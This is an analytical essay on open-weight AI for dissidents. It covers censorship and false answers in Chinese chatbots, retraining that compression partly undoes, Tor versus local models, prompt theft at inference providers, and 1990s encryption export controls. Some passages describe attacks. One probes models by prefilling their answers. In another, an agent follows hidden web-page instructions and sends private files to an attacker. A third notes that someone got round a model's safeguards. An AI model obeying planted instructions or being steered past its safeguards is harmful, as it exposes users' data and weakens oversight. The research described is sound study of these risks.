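Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the compulsory registration, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

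In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

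When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. One of the American models, Meta's Llama 2, was open-weight, so openness did not cause the higher refusal rates.

Users can tell from a refusal that information is missing, but not from a false answer. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the essential facts. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate by this standard, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer explained internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, and said the government was creating "a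 clean space" for the people. Some of these errors may be due to gaps in the models' knowledge, but the answer about censorship reads like an official statement.

People who already know the facts will notice such answers, so those most likely to be misled are the people who ask because they don't know. They are also the people uncensored information could help most.

Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or had learned from different text. In either case, they should also have done badly on uncontroversial subjects, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules. This suggests that government regulation was the cause, but as Pan and Xu say, a comparison of this kind can't prove it, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it was more forthcoming.

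These figures are limited evidence about a model on someone's laptop today. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and the newest model they tested dates from early 2025. They also reached the models through the companies' servers, which can add controls that a downloaded copy would not have. In separate manual tests, for example, Ernie Bot sometimes deleted a whole conversation after a forbidden question. A downloaded copy might therefore answer somewhat more freely.

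Counting only refusals can also make a model's answers look much freer than they are. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Leonard Lin's tests of Qwen 2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what Pan and Xu found for other models. But its Chinese replies varied widely, and some contained lectures or nationalist propaganda.

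DeepSeek answered nearly two-thirds of a set of questions that Pan and Xu had chosen mostly because they were sensitive, and most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with the Communist Party. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an article by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), therefore overstates the problem when it concludes from tests of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen that Chinese AI offers "no prospect of access to reliable information at this stage".

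Switching to a model from outside China helps users get facts about China, but the model may still refuse to help them express dissent. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, reports tests of ten commercial models. When testers asked for flyers or poems criticising a government, the models refused 14 percent of the time for countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of the time for countries that restrict it.

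### How well can retraining remove it?

Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can correct these faults. Stanley's example was Perplexity's modified version of DeepSeek's R1, released in February 2025 as R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors. The company collected about 40,000 questions on these subjects in several languages, prepared factual answers and trained the model further on them. On the company's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the modified model showed almost no censorship and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

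Can Rager and colleagues tested R1 1776 independently in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), with more mixed results. They developed a way to find subjects that a model avoids without having to guess them first. They write the opening words of the model's answer themselves, so that it continues by naming topics it would not normally list, and then use those topics to search for more. The correction held in a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, but when they compressed the model, refusals that followed the Party's line came back.

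Compression stores each weight less precisely so that a large model fits on cheaper hardware, such as an ordinary laptop. The version a dissident can afford to run may therefore be more censored than the one the developer tested. This is one result for one model, and it does not show that every correction is so fragile. Lin found little or no sign of the problem in some retrained versions of Qwen 2. Still, the result suggests that further training can hide a refusal without fully removing it, and that people should test the exact file they intend to use.

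Perplexity's method also depended on knowing which topics to test. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A list of political subjects would be unlikely to include a tourist attraction. Plausible falsehoods are even harder to find than refusals, because the tester must already know the truth.

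Even so, an incomplete correction is better than none, and outsiders can't correct a closed model at all. Other people can also check the correction, as Rager and colleagues did. Most users can't retrain or check a model themselves, so they have to trust whoever retrained it. They may have good reason to trust Perplexity more than a company that answers to Chinese regulators, but they still rely on someone else's judgement of what a truthful answer is.

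### Censored text in models trained elsewhere

Choosing an American model, open or closed, only partly avoids the problem. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, argues that censorship in one country can affect AI built in another. A company that wants its model to work in Chinese needs a great deal of Chinese text, much of it from websites inside China. Censors have removed some of what people wrote there, fear has stopped people from writing more, and the government has added propaganda. A model trained on this text can become biased even if nobody at the company intends it.

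Yang and Roberts had tested a simple version of this in 2021 by training the same kind of language software separately on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Wikipedia and the censored Baidu Baike. The software placed words used in similar contexts close together. In the version trained on Wikipedia, "democracy" was closer to "stability", while in the one trained on Baidu Baike it was closer to "chaos". The two versions also produced different results when used in a program that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative.

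Modern language models learn from far more text, but evidence suggests they have the same weakness. A study in *Nature* found Chinese state propaganda in more than three million documents in CulturaX, a public collection of text for training language models (reported in Fortune, 2026). These documents are a small fraction of the collection's Chinese text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship in every model it tested, using software that was 91 percent accurate at telling censored from uncensored text. It warns that Chinese speakers abroad may now get information that censors had shaped for people in China.

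The effect of censored training text is probably much weaker than that of deliberate censorship. American models learned from Chinese text too, and they answered almost all of Pan and Xu's questions. The Chinese models differed less between Chinese and English than they did from the American models, which suggests that the language of the text matters less than what a company does with the model afterwards. Censored text is more likely to affect which facts a model mentions and how favourably it describes a government than whether it answers. According to Fortune, there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

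Published weights are only a partial remedy. Further training can teach a model to answer a question it has been avoiding, but it can't supply information about a protest that nobody was able to write about. To find such gaps, outsiders need to see the model's training data. The researchers could search CulturaX because it is public, but the training data of most open-weight models is not.

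## Does a model on one's own computer protect a user as encryption and Tor do?

A model running on a dissident's own computer hides her question more completely than Tor could, because nobody else receives it. But it does not hide whom she writes to or which sites she visits, which is what Tor is for. The open models closest to ChatGPT are also too big for an ordinary laptop, so to use one she would usually have to send her question to someone else's machine.

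### How Tor handles one request

An encrypted connection to a website hides the contents of a page from the user's internet provider, but not which site she is visiting. A VPN hides the site from the provider, but then the VPN company knows both who she is and which site she is visiting. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson's *Tor* (2004) describes a network that divides this knowledge among at least three relays.

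Suppose a woman in Tehran wants to read a blocked London newspaper.

1. Her Tor program downloads a signed list of relays and picks three.
2. It agrees on a secret key with the first relay. Through the first relay it agrees on another key with the second, and through both of them on a third key with the third. The relays that pass these exchanges along can't work out the later keys.
3. The program encrypts her request R with the third relay's key, encrypts the result with the second relay's key, and encrypts that with the first relay's key. What leaves her computer is E₁(E₂(E₃(R))).
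4. The first relay removes the outer layer and sends E₂(E₃(R)) to the second, which removes another layer and sends E₃(R) to the third.
5. The third relay removes the last layer and asks the newspaper for the page. On the way back each relay adds a layer, and her program removes all three.

Her internet provider sees her connection to the first relay and can tell that she is using Tor, because the list of relays is public, but it can't see what she is reading. The first relay has her address and the second relay's. The second has only the addresses of the first and third relays. The third receives a request for the newspaper's site without her address, and it can also read the page if the site doesn't use encryption. The newspaper sees a request from the third relay and can't tell who sent it, unless she logs in or her browser reveals her identity.

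The relays throw away their keys afterwards, so someone who recorded the traffic and later seizes a relay can't decrypt it. Tor also slows browsing. In tests for the 2004 paper, the front page of CNN took about 0.3 seconds to load directly and typically 2.8 seconds through Tor.

### Where Tor's protection runs out

Dingledine and colleagues acknowledge that Tor does not protect against someone who can watch both ends of a connection. Such an observer can match the traffic without breaking any encryption. If bursts of data leave the newspaper just before bursts of the same size reach a flat in Tehran, they probably belong together. Relays could prevent this by holding data back and shuffling it, as some anonymous email systems do, but browsing would then be much too slow.

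Iran's government probably can't watch a newspaper's servers in London, but it could volunteer to run Tor relays. If an attacker controls m of the network's N relays and users choose relays at random, the attacker controls both the first and the last relay in about (m/N)² of connections. With a tenth of the relays, the attacker controls both in only 1 percent of connections, but a user who makes 100 separate connections has a 63 percent chance of at least one such connection (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Later versions of Tor therefore keep the same first relay for months. Nine users in ten then have a first relay the attacker doesn't control and are safe from this attack until that relay changes, but the tenth is exposed repeatedly.

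Tor protects people less well when the site they visit is in their own country, because the same government can watch both ends of the connection. This is the case when someone in Iran posts on an Iranian forum.

The 2004 design did not try to hide who was using Tor. A government could block every relay address on the public list, or question people who connected to one. Tor's developers later added bridges, which are relays that they leave off the list and whose addresses they give out a few at a time. China responded by contacting suspected bridges and blocking any that replied using the Tor protocol. Newer bridges ignore anyone without the right secret and disguise their traffic. One kind makes it look like random data, and another, Snowflake, makes it look like a video call to a volunteer's web browser. A bridge can hide the use of Tor from an internet provider, but someone who can watch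 both ends of a connection can still link them by timing.

Tor also needs many users to protect any one of them. Dingledine and colleagues write that anonymity systems "hide users among users", and they count ease of use as part of security because a program that is hard to use attracts fewer people. In December 2013 a Harvard student used Tor to email a false bomb threat to get out of an exam. Investigators checked who had used Tor on the university's wireless network at about that time, which led them to the student, who confessed. The same check would have been almost worthless if thousands of students had been using Tor that morning.

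### The same question put to ChatGPT and to a laptop

A prompt to ChatGPT or Claude travels over an encrypted connection. The user's internet provider can see which service she is using, when, and roughly how much she sends, but not what she writes. The company's server then decrypts the prompt and normally keeps it in memory as readable text while the model works on it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The company usually knows her internet address and account too, so it knows both who is asking and what she wants, which Tor keeps apart.

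A user's stored chats can reach people she never expected to read them. Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity* reports that in January 2025 security researchers found a DeepSeek database, including users' chat histories, open to the public. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* sought more than 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. Neither case targeted dissidents, but a police force could also get chats from an exposed database or through a legal demand.

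When a user runs a model on her own computer, her prompts and the model's answers don't travel over a network. Her internet provider may notice when she downloads the model, but the download doesn't reveal what she will ask it. She could avoid being noticed by copying the file from a friend, and she can then disconnect the computer from the internet.

| | A web page through Tor | A prompt to ChatGPT or Claude | A prompt to an offline local model |
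|---|---|---|---|
| Her internet provider | Sees that she uses Tor, unless a bridge disguises it, but not the site | Sees the service and the time, but not the prompt | Sees nothing |
| Machines in between | The first relay knows her address, the third knows the site, and the second knows neither | Carry encrypted data that they can't read | There are none |
| Whoever answers | The site sees the request but not her address | The company sees the prompt, her address and usually her account | Her own computer |
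| Someone watching both ends | Can probably match her to the site by timing | Learns little more than her provider does | Has nothing to watch |
| A later court order or theft | Finds no usable keys at the relays, but perhaps a record at the site | Finds any chats the company has kept | Finds only what is on her computer |

Tor hides which sites a person visits and whom they communicate with, while a local model hides what its user asks. Tor becomes safer as more people use it, but a local model is just as private if only one person in a country uses it. Neither protects a user if the police seize her unlocked laptop or infect it with spyware, because they can then read what she reads.

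A local model and Tor hide different things, so neither can replace the other. If a dissident uses ChatGPT through Tor, OpenAI doesn't see her internet address, but it can still read her prompt, and a plan for a march from a particular mosque on a particular day may be enough to identify her. In Gladstein's November essay for the Journal of Democracy, the dissident plans her protest on a local model and then "gets the word out before dawn". The model protects only the planning, so she needs something like Signal, the end-to-end encrypted messaging app, to send the plan to other people, and something like Tor to publish it anonymously.

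The table also applies only to a model that stays offline, and most of the assistants Gladstein is enthusiastic about go online. An agent that searches the web reveals its queries to the search engine, and one that takes instructions through Telegram may reveal them to Telegram. The Human Rights Foundation's guide for activists, *AI for Individual Rights*, says that "Agents are not privacy tools" and advises against giving them any sensitive information. Access Now describes a worse danger, in which an agent with access to private files may read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them, sending the files to an attacker. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the agent itself sends the files. A chatbot on a disconnected laptop is the most private arrangement, but it can do less for an activist than an agent with internet access.

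### What an ordinary computer can run

Gladstein concedes that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run a personal agent. Laptops do better, but the limit is much the same. A computer has to hold the model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed, so the memory it needs is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up:

- A small model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs about 4, which many laptops can spare.
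- A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes even after the same compression.

The security company Dragos has listed complete machines for people who want to host models themselves. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article by the online community anoni.net, the cheapest is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 250 billion compressed weights. Compression may also restore political censorship, since it brought back some of what Perplexity had trained out of DeepSeek's R1.

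There are useful models between these extremes. The Human Rights Foundation reported in its newsletter that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer and NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both meant to run agents on a personal computer. So not all local models are as weak as those that run on phones. But an old computer may be unable to run even a small model. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026), who make a private journal app, write that their model runs on most mainstream computers, and that they offer a cloud version because not everyone has a new enough computer. Activists in poor countries are presumably less likely than most people to have one.

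People who say that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones are usually talking about models much bigger than those that run on a home computer. Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but it compares the best open model with the best closed one. Kimi K3, one of the leading open models, needs expensive hardware. Gladstein writes in his July essay that the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs. He may well be right about models such as Kimi K3, but most activists can't run them at home.

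### Open models on other people's servers

Renting a large model is far cheaper than buying a machine to run it. Companies called inference providers run open models on their own servers, and services such as OpenRouter pass each customer's request to one of many providers. The request may go through several machines, as it would in Tor, but every company in the chain can read the whole prompt, while a relay in the middle of Tor's chain learns almost nothing.

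*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the English edition of anoni.net's article, describes how Dragos tested whether anyone was stealing prompts. Over several months, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so that if anyone tried the keys, the researchers would know which prompt had leaked.

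At least three providers had leaked prompts, and all three learned of it from Dragos. The intruders took every request the researchers sent to one provider during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen prompts had gone through services that promised "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't routinely store them. Such a promise gives some protection against a later court order, but it can't stop a thief who copies prompts as they arrive. Dragos also found a resale market in which the cheapest seller gets the request and can keep a copy. Some sellers appeared to be individuals working from home connections.

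OpenRouter removed three providers and said that nobody had broken into its systems. A year earlier, the Human Rights Foundation had named OpenRouter in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) as an example of a proxy, a service that mixes one user's prompts with other people's before passing them on. The foundation rightly ranked proxies as the least private of the three kinds of tool it recommended, because a proxy can make it harder to tell who sent a prompt but adds another company that can read the prompt.

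An open model on a rented server may be less private than ChatGPT if several small companies handle the prompt instead of a single large one.

### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is meant to let people use a machine without its owner being able to read their data. The processor keeps part of the computer's memory encrypted, so the rest of the machine and the people who run it can read only scrambled data. This part of memory is called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave.

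The user also needs to know that the sealed area isn't running a program that copies her prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how she can check. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies which code is running. Her app compares it with a published fingerprint of the source code, which outsiders can inspect. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt so that only that code can decrypt it. The journal app, for example, checks signed evidence from both the processor and the graphics chip, refuses processor firmware older than a set version, and sends nothing if any check fails.

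The private model that the Human Rights Foundation offers its activists has run in a sealed environment of this kind since May 2026. Gladstein, in his July essay for the Journal of Democracy, compares the sealed option to Signal, whose servers pass on messages without ever having the key to decrypt them. The comparison overstates the sealed option's protection, because a sealed machine has to decrypt the prompt before the model can work on it. The user's privacy therefore depends on the chip and on every program inside the sealed area.

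Several of those programs failed in November 2026. Phala, which runs only sealed models, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped. Miller reports that the server the intruders reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, nobody had set the password that should have protected a control channel in the software that serves the models, and an attacker used the channel to run malicious code between 6 and 8 November. A volunteer reviewer found that Venice, which resells such services, could substitute its own encryption key and read the model's answers. Four earlier volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

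None of these attackers had to defeat the hardware, and Miller thinks sealed hardware would have stopped the theft at Phala if the company had used it properly. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the sealed areas of current Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They called the attack TEE.fail. Because it requires physical access, it matters to a dissident which country the server is in.

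Sealed hardware is still much better than an ordinary rented server, and it is cheap. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) recommends Maple, which offers several large open models in sealed environments for $20 a month and has a free plan. A DGX Spark costs as much as 29 years of that subscription. Maple also accepts Bitcoin, which partly answers Gladstein's worry about people without a suitable bank card.

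### Are open weights the only private way?

In his November essay, Gladstein calls open weights "the only way a dissident can use AI" for research and creative work without leaking information to a regime. The Dragos test shows what can happen to prompts on rented servers, so open weights are clearly not enough by themselves, but it is harder to settle whether they are necessary.

Iran can't necessarily read a prompt just because OpenAI can, but part of the claim depends on treating the regime and the company alike. India and Thailand, Gladstein's other two examples, have treaties with the United States that let them ask for evidence in criminal cases. Iran has no such treaty, and its government would probably have to rely on hackers or a bribed employee. The danger of a closed model therefore differs a great deal from country to country. A dissident may still reasonably refuse to risk her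 freedom by relying on a foreign company's security.

Closed models can also run in sealed hardware. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing "Private Inference", which lets its models process encrypted prompts that OpenAI cannot see. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that only a small group of business customers can use it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), OpenAI has not set a price, and a companion product automatically screens customers' data for safety problems without showing the underlying content to OpenAI's staff. A dissident would want to know what this screening flags and who receives the reports.

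This technology doesn't need open weights. Outsiders have to inspect the software around the weights, because it could send a prompt elsewhere, while the weights are only numbers and can't. A company could publish that software and still keep its weights secret. The Canadian company Cohere plans to publish the software behind its sealed service so that outsiders can inspect it.

A third method, homomorphic encryption, would not even require trust in a chip. A computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer that only the user can unlock. This would be a true equivalent of end-to-end encryption. On 30 November the company Belfort released the first language model to run entirely this way, according to De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. It produces two tokens, or pieces of words, per second. A short answer might take a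 few minutes, and an agent's task that needed 100,000 tokens would take about 14 hours. The model is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which a decent laptop can run, so for now the method gives a dissident little that she couldn't get by running the model on her own computer.

Gladstein's claim is therefore close to the truth about what an individual activist can get today. If she wants a capable model whose operator can't read her prompts, her practical choices are a local open model or an open model in sealed hardware. But the claim is wrong about what is possible, and it may soon be wrong in practice too if OpenAI offers its private service to everyone.

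Even then, OpenAI could close her account, withdraw from her country or end the service, none of which would affect a model on her laptop.

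## Can a government stop a published tool from spreading?

The US government spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. It never stopped determined people from getting strong encryption, but for several years it kept the encryption weak in the products most foreigners used. Governments are no better able to recall open-weight models that developers have already published, but they have a much better chance of controlling what developers publish next.

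### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the US Munitions List covered encryption software as well as tanks and missiles, so a company needed a State Department licence to export such software. From 1992, officials readily approved mass-market programs if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

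| Key length | Possible keys | Public demonstration of an attack | When American companies could widely export it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 1995: a French researcher, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers, took eight days | 1992 |
| 56 bits | About 72,000 trillion | 1998: a machine that EFF built for less than $250,000 took 56 hours | 1998 |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None | 2000 |

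Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, ignored this system. In June 1991 he finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files, and gave it to friends who posted it on American computer networks. People abroad soon had copies. In 1993 customs investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, and federal prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. PGP kept spreading during the investigation. Zimmermann later told Congress that someone in Latvia had written to him in 1993 to say that PGP was in use from the Baltic to the Far East and would help democrats if a dictatorship took over Russia.

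The export rules did not cover books. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's whole source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily. When a new version came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt the program by scanning some 6,000 printed pages.

### The Clipper chip

The government's alternative was to let people have strong encryption and keep a spare key. It announced the Clipper chip, intended mainly for telephones, in April 1993. The chip was supposed to work like this:

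1. Each chip has its own permanent key. Two federal agencies hold half of it each.
2. The two phones agree on a fresh key for each call. The chip encrypts that key with its permanent key and transmits the result alongside the conversation.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap get both halves of the permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the transmitted key with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try false values until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average and roughly an hour or less. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would recover nothing useful.

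Engineers could have fixed that flaw, but finding customers was much harder. The scheme was voluntary, the cipher was secret, and a company in Frankfurt had no reason to buy a phone when the US government held a copy of its key, so few buyers outside the government wanted one. Officials then tried to trade export permission for access. From the end of 1996, a company could export 56-bit encryption products if it promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys.

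### Code as speech

Meanwhile, two academics were asking the courts whether the government could require a licence to publish a program. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written a cipher called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the program or the paper describing it. The district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. American courts very rarely allow prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts the case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, an article for the legal site Lawfare (2024).

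In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code. The opinion never became binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government let Bernstein post his work before the court could rule.

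Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to share ideas about programming.

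Even after those two rulings, the government could still restrict code in some cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. By then people had copied the program all over the world and printed it on T-shirts, so the film studios won the constitutional argument but didn't stop the program from spreading.

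Campaigners summed up these cases as "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks they establish only that something can be speech even though it is code. Whether a particular restriction targets what the code expresses or what it does is a separate question.

### Why the rules loosened

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength after a single review, and let anyone post free source code online after notifying officials by email.

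Foreign encryption products made the old rules increasingly pointless. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The US government had tried to restrict this foreign supply in December 1998 by persuading the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 exporting countries, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But the agreement exempted software in the public domain, which by then included several good ciphers.

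Commercial demand was probably the main reason the government loosened its controls on encryption. It made its first big exception for banks in 1997 and extended it the next year to insurers, health companies and online merchants. These businesses had no quarrel with the NSA, but they needed to move money and records safely. Weak encryption was therefore hurting companies that politicians did not want to offend, much as in Zuckerman's cute cat theory. By 1999, a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have ended most of the controls.

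The courts get more credit for loosening the export rules than the timing supports. The government had already loosened the rules twice before Bernstein won his appeal in May 1999, and the decision in Junger's case came three months after the last big change. EFF, which represented Bernstein, says his case changed the export regulations. That is plausible for the part of the 2000 rules that freed source code, since the government announced the new policy four months after losing on that point. It is less plausible for commercial products, which the courts had said little about.

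### What the controls delayed

The export controls had an effect even though anyone abroad who wanted PGP could have it, because most people never looked for it. They used the encryption that came with their browser or office software, which was weak outside North America until about 2000. Lotus, whose Notes software many large organisations used for email, found a compromise in 1996. Its international edition had a 64-bit key, but Lotus gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only the other 40. As the NSA wanted, this protected foreign companies well against thieves but poorly against the US government.

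An intelligence agency could therefore regard the 1990s as a partial success. For most of a decade, the controls kept the ordinary traffic of foreign companies and officials easy to read. An Australian program called Fortify could upgrade an exported Netscape browser to 128 bits, but users first had to know that their encryption was weak. This was friction in Roberts's sense, a small obstacle that deterred most people.

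It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people in the United States 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP. Only a third of them succeeded, though nobody there needed a licence to use the program. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until early 2017, seventeen years after the controls ended. Strong encryption would have spread slowly even without the controls, because it was awkward to use and websites had little incentive to offer it.

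### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of export rules against an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to deny its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was more restricted because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was essentially the same model with safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

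The letter was an "is informed" notice, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Commerce can use such a notice to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had got round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the method exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

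The ban was short. By 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser had referred to its reversal in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). On 9 July, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that the controls were gone.

As in the PGP affair, officials treated software as a weapon and foreigners as the danger, even foreigners working in American offices. Anthropic replied that the same ability was available elsewhere, as American software companies had argued in the 1990s. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, uses the comparison with cryptography to ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily.

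The two cases are nearly opposite as precedents for control, though. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP, because other people had it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, because every copy they were using was on servers it controlled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models usually stay in the United States and only access to them crosses the border. Lawyers are therefore unsure whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, but there is much less doubt that a government can stop such access.

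The episode supports Gladstein's complaint about closed models better than anything in his own essay. A dissident in Bangkok could have lost her assistant overnight because of a dispute that had nothing to do with her, while a model on her laptop would have kept working. But she would have lost it for less than three weeks, and she could have used an older Claude model in the meantime.

The ban may have helped open models more than it helped American security. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence, advertising access that no border could interrupt. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the ban, but training a model takes longer than a day, so the ban can have influenced only their timing and advertising.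 They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026, but that rise mostly reflects a shift that was under way before June.

### Why a model is harder to rebuild than a cipher

Publishing an open-weight model puts it beyond its developer's control, just as PGP was beyond Zimmermann's control once his friends had published it. Even the industry letter in favour of open weights that Microsoft published concedes this. But encryption also escaped control because people who had no copy of a program could write their own.

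PGP relied on RSA, a public-key cipher that fits on a page of a textbook. The recipient publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To encrypt a message m, the sender calculates

c = mᵉ mod n

which is the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The recipient gets the message back with m = cᵈ mod n. If n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64, and 64 less 33 is 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves 4 again. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the arithmetic is the same. In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back squeezed RSA into a few lines of code that people put in their email signatures.

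A textbook on language models is much less useful to someone without a data centre. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it published in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on high-end chips. A single chip would have needed about 3,500 years. At $2 an hour, the chips would have cost about $60 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few organisations can afford that, and even fewer will release the resulting model for free.

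The barrier to building a model is lower than it looks. At the end of 2024 DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip hours for its V3 model, less than a tenth of Meta's figure, though DeepSeek's count left out earlier experiments. Developers can also use distillation, a shortcut in which they train a model on the answers of a better one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added new defences against distillation in October after what the company called attempts on an industrial scale. The number of organisations that could build a given model therefore grows over time, but it is still tiny compared with the number of programmers who could write a cipher in 1995.

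### Control before release

Developers are the obvious target for government action. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and the latest from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Beijing therefore has more power over the supply than any other government, and during 2026 it began to consider using that power.

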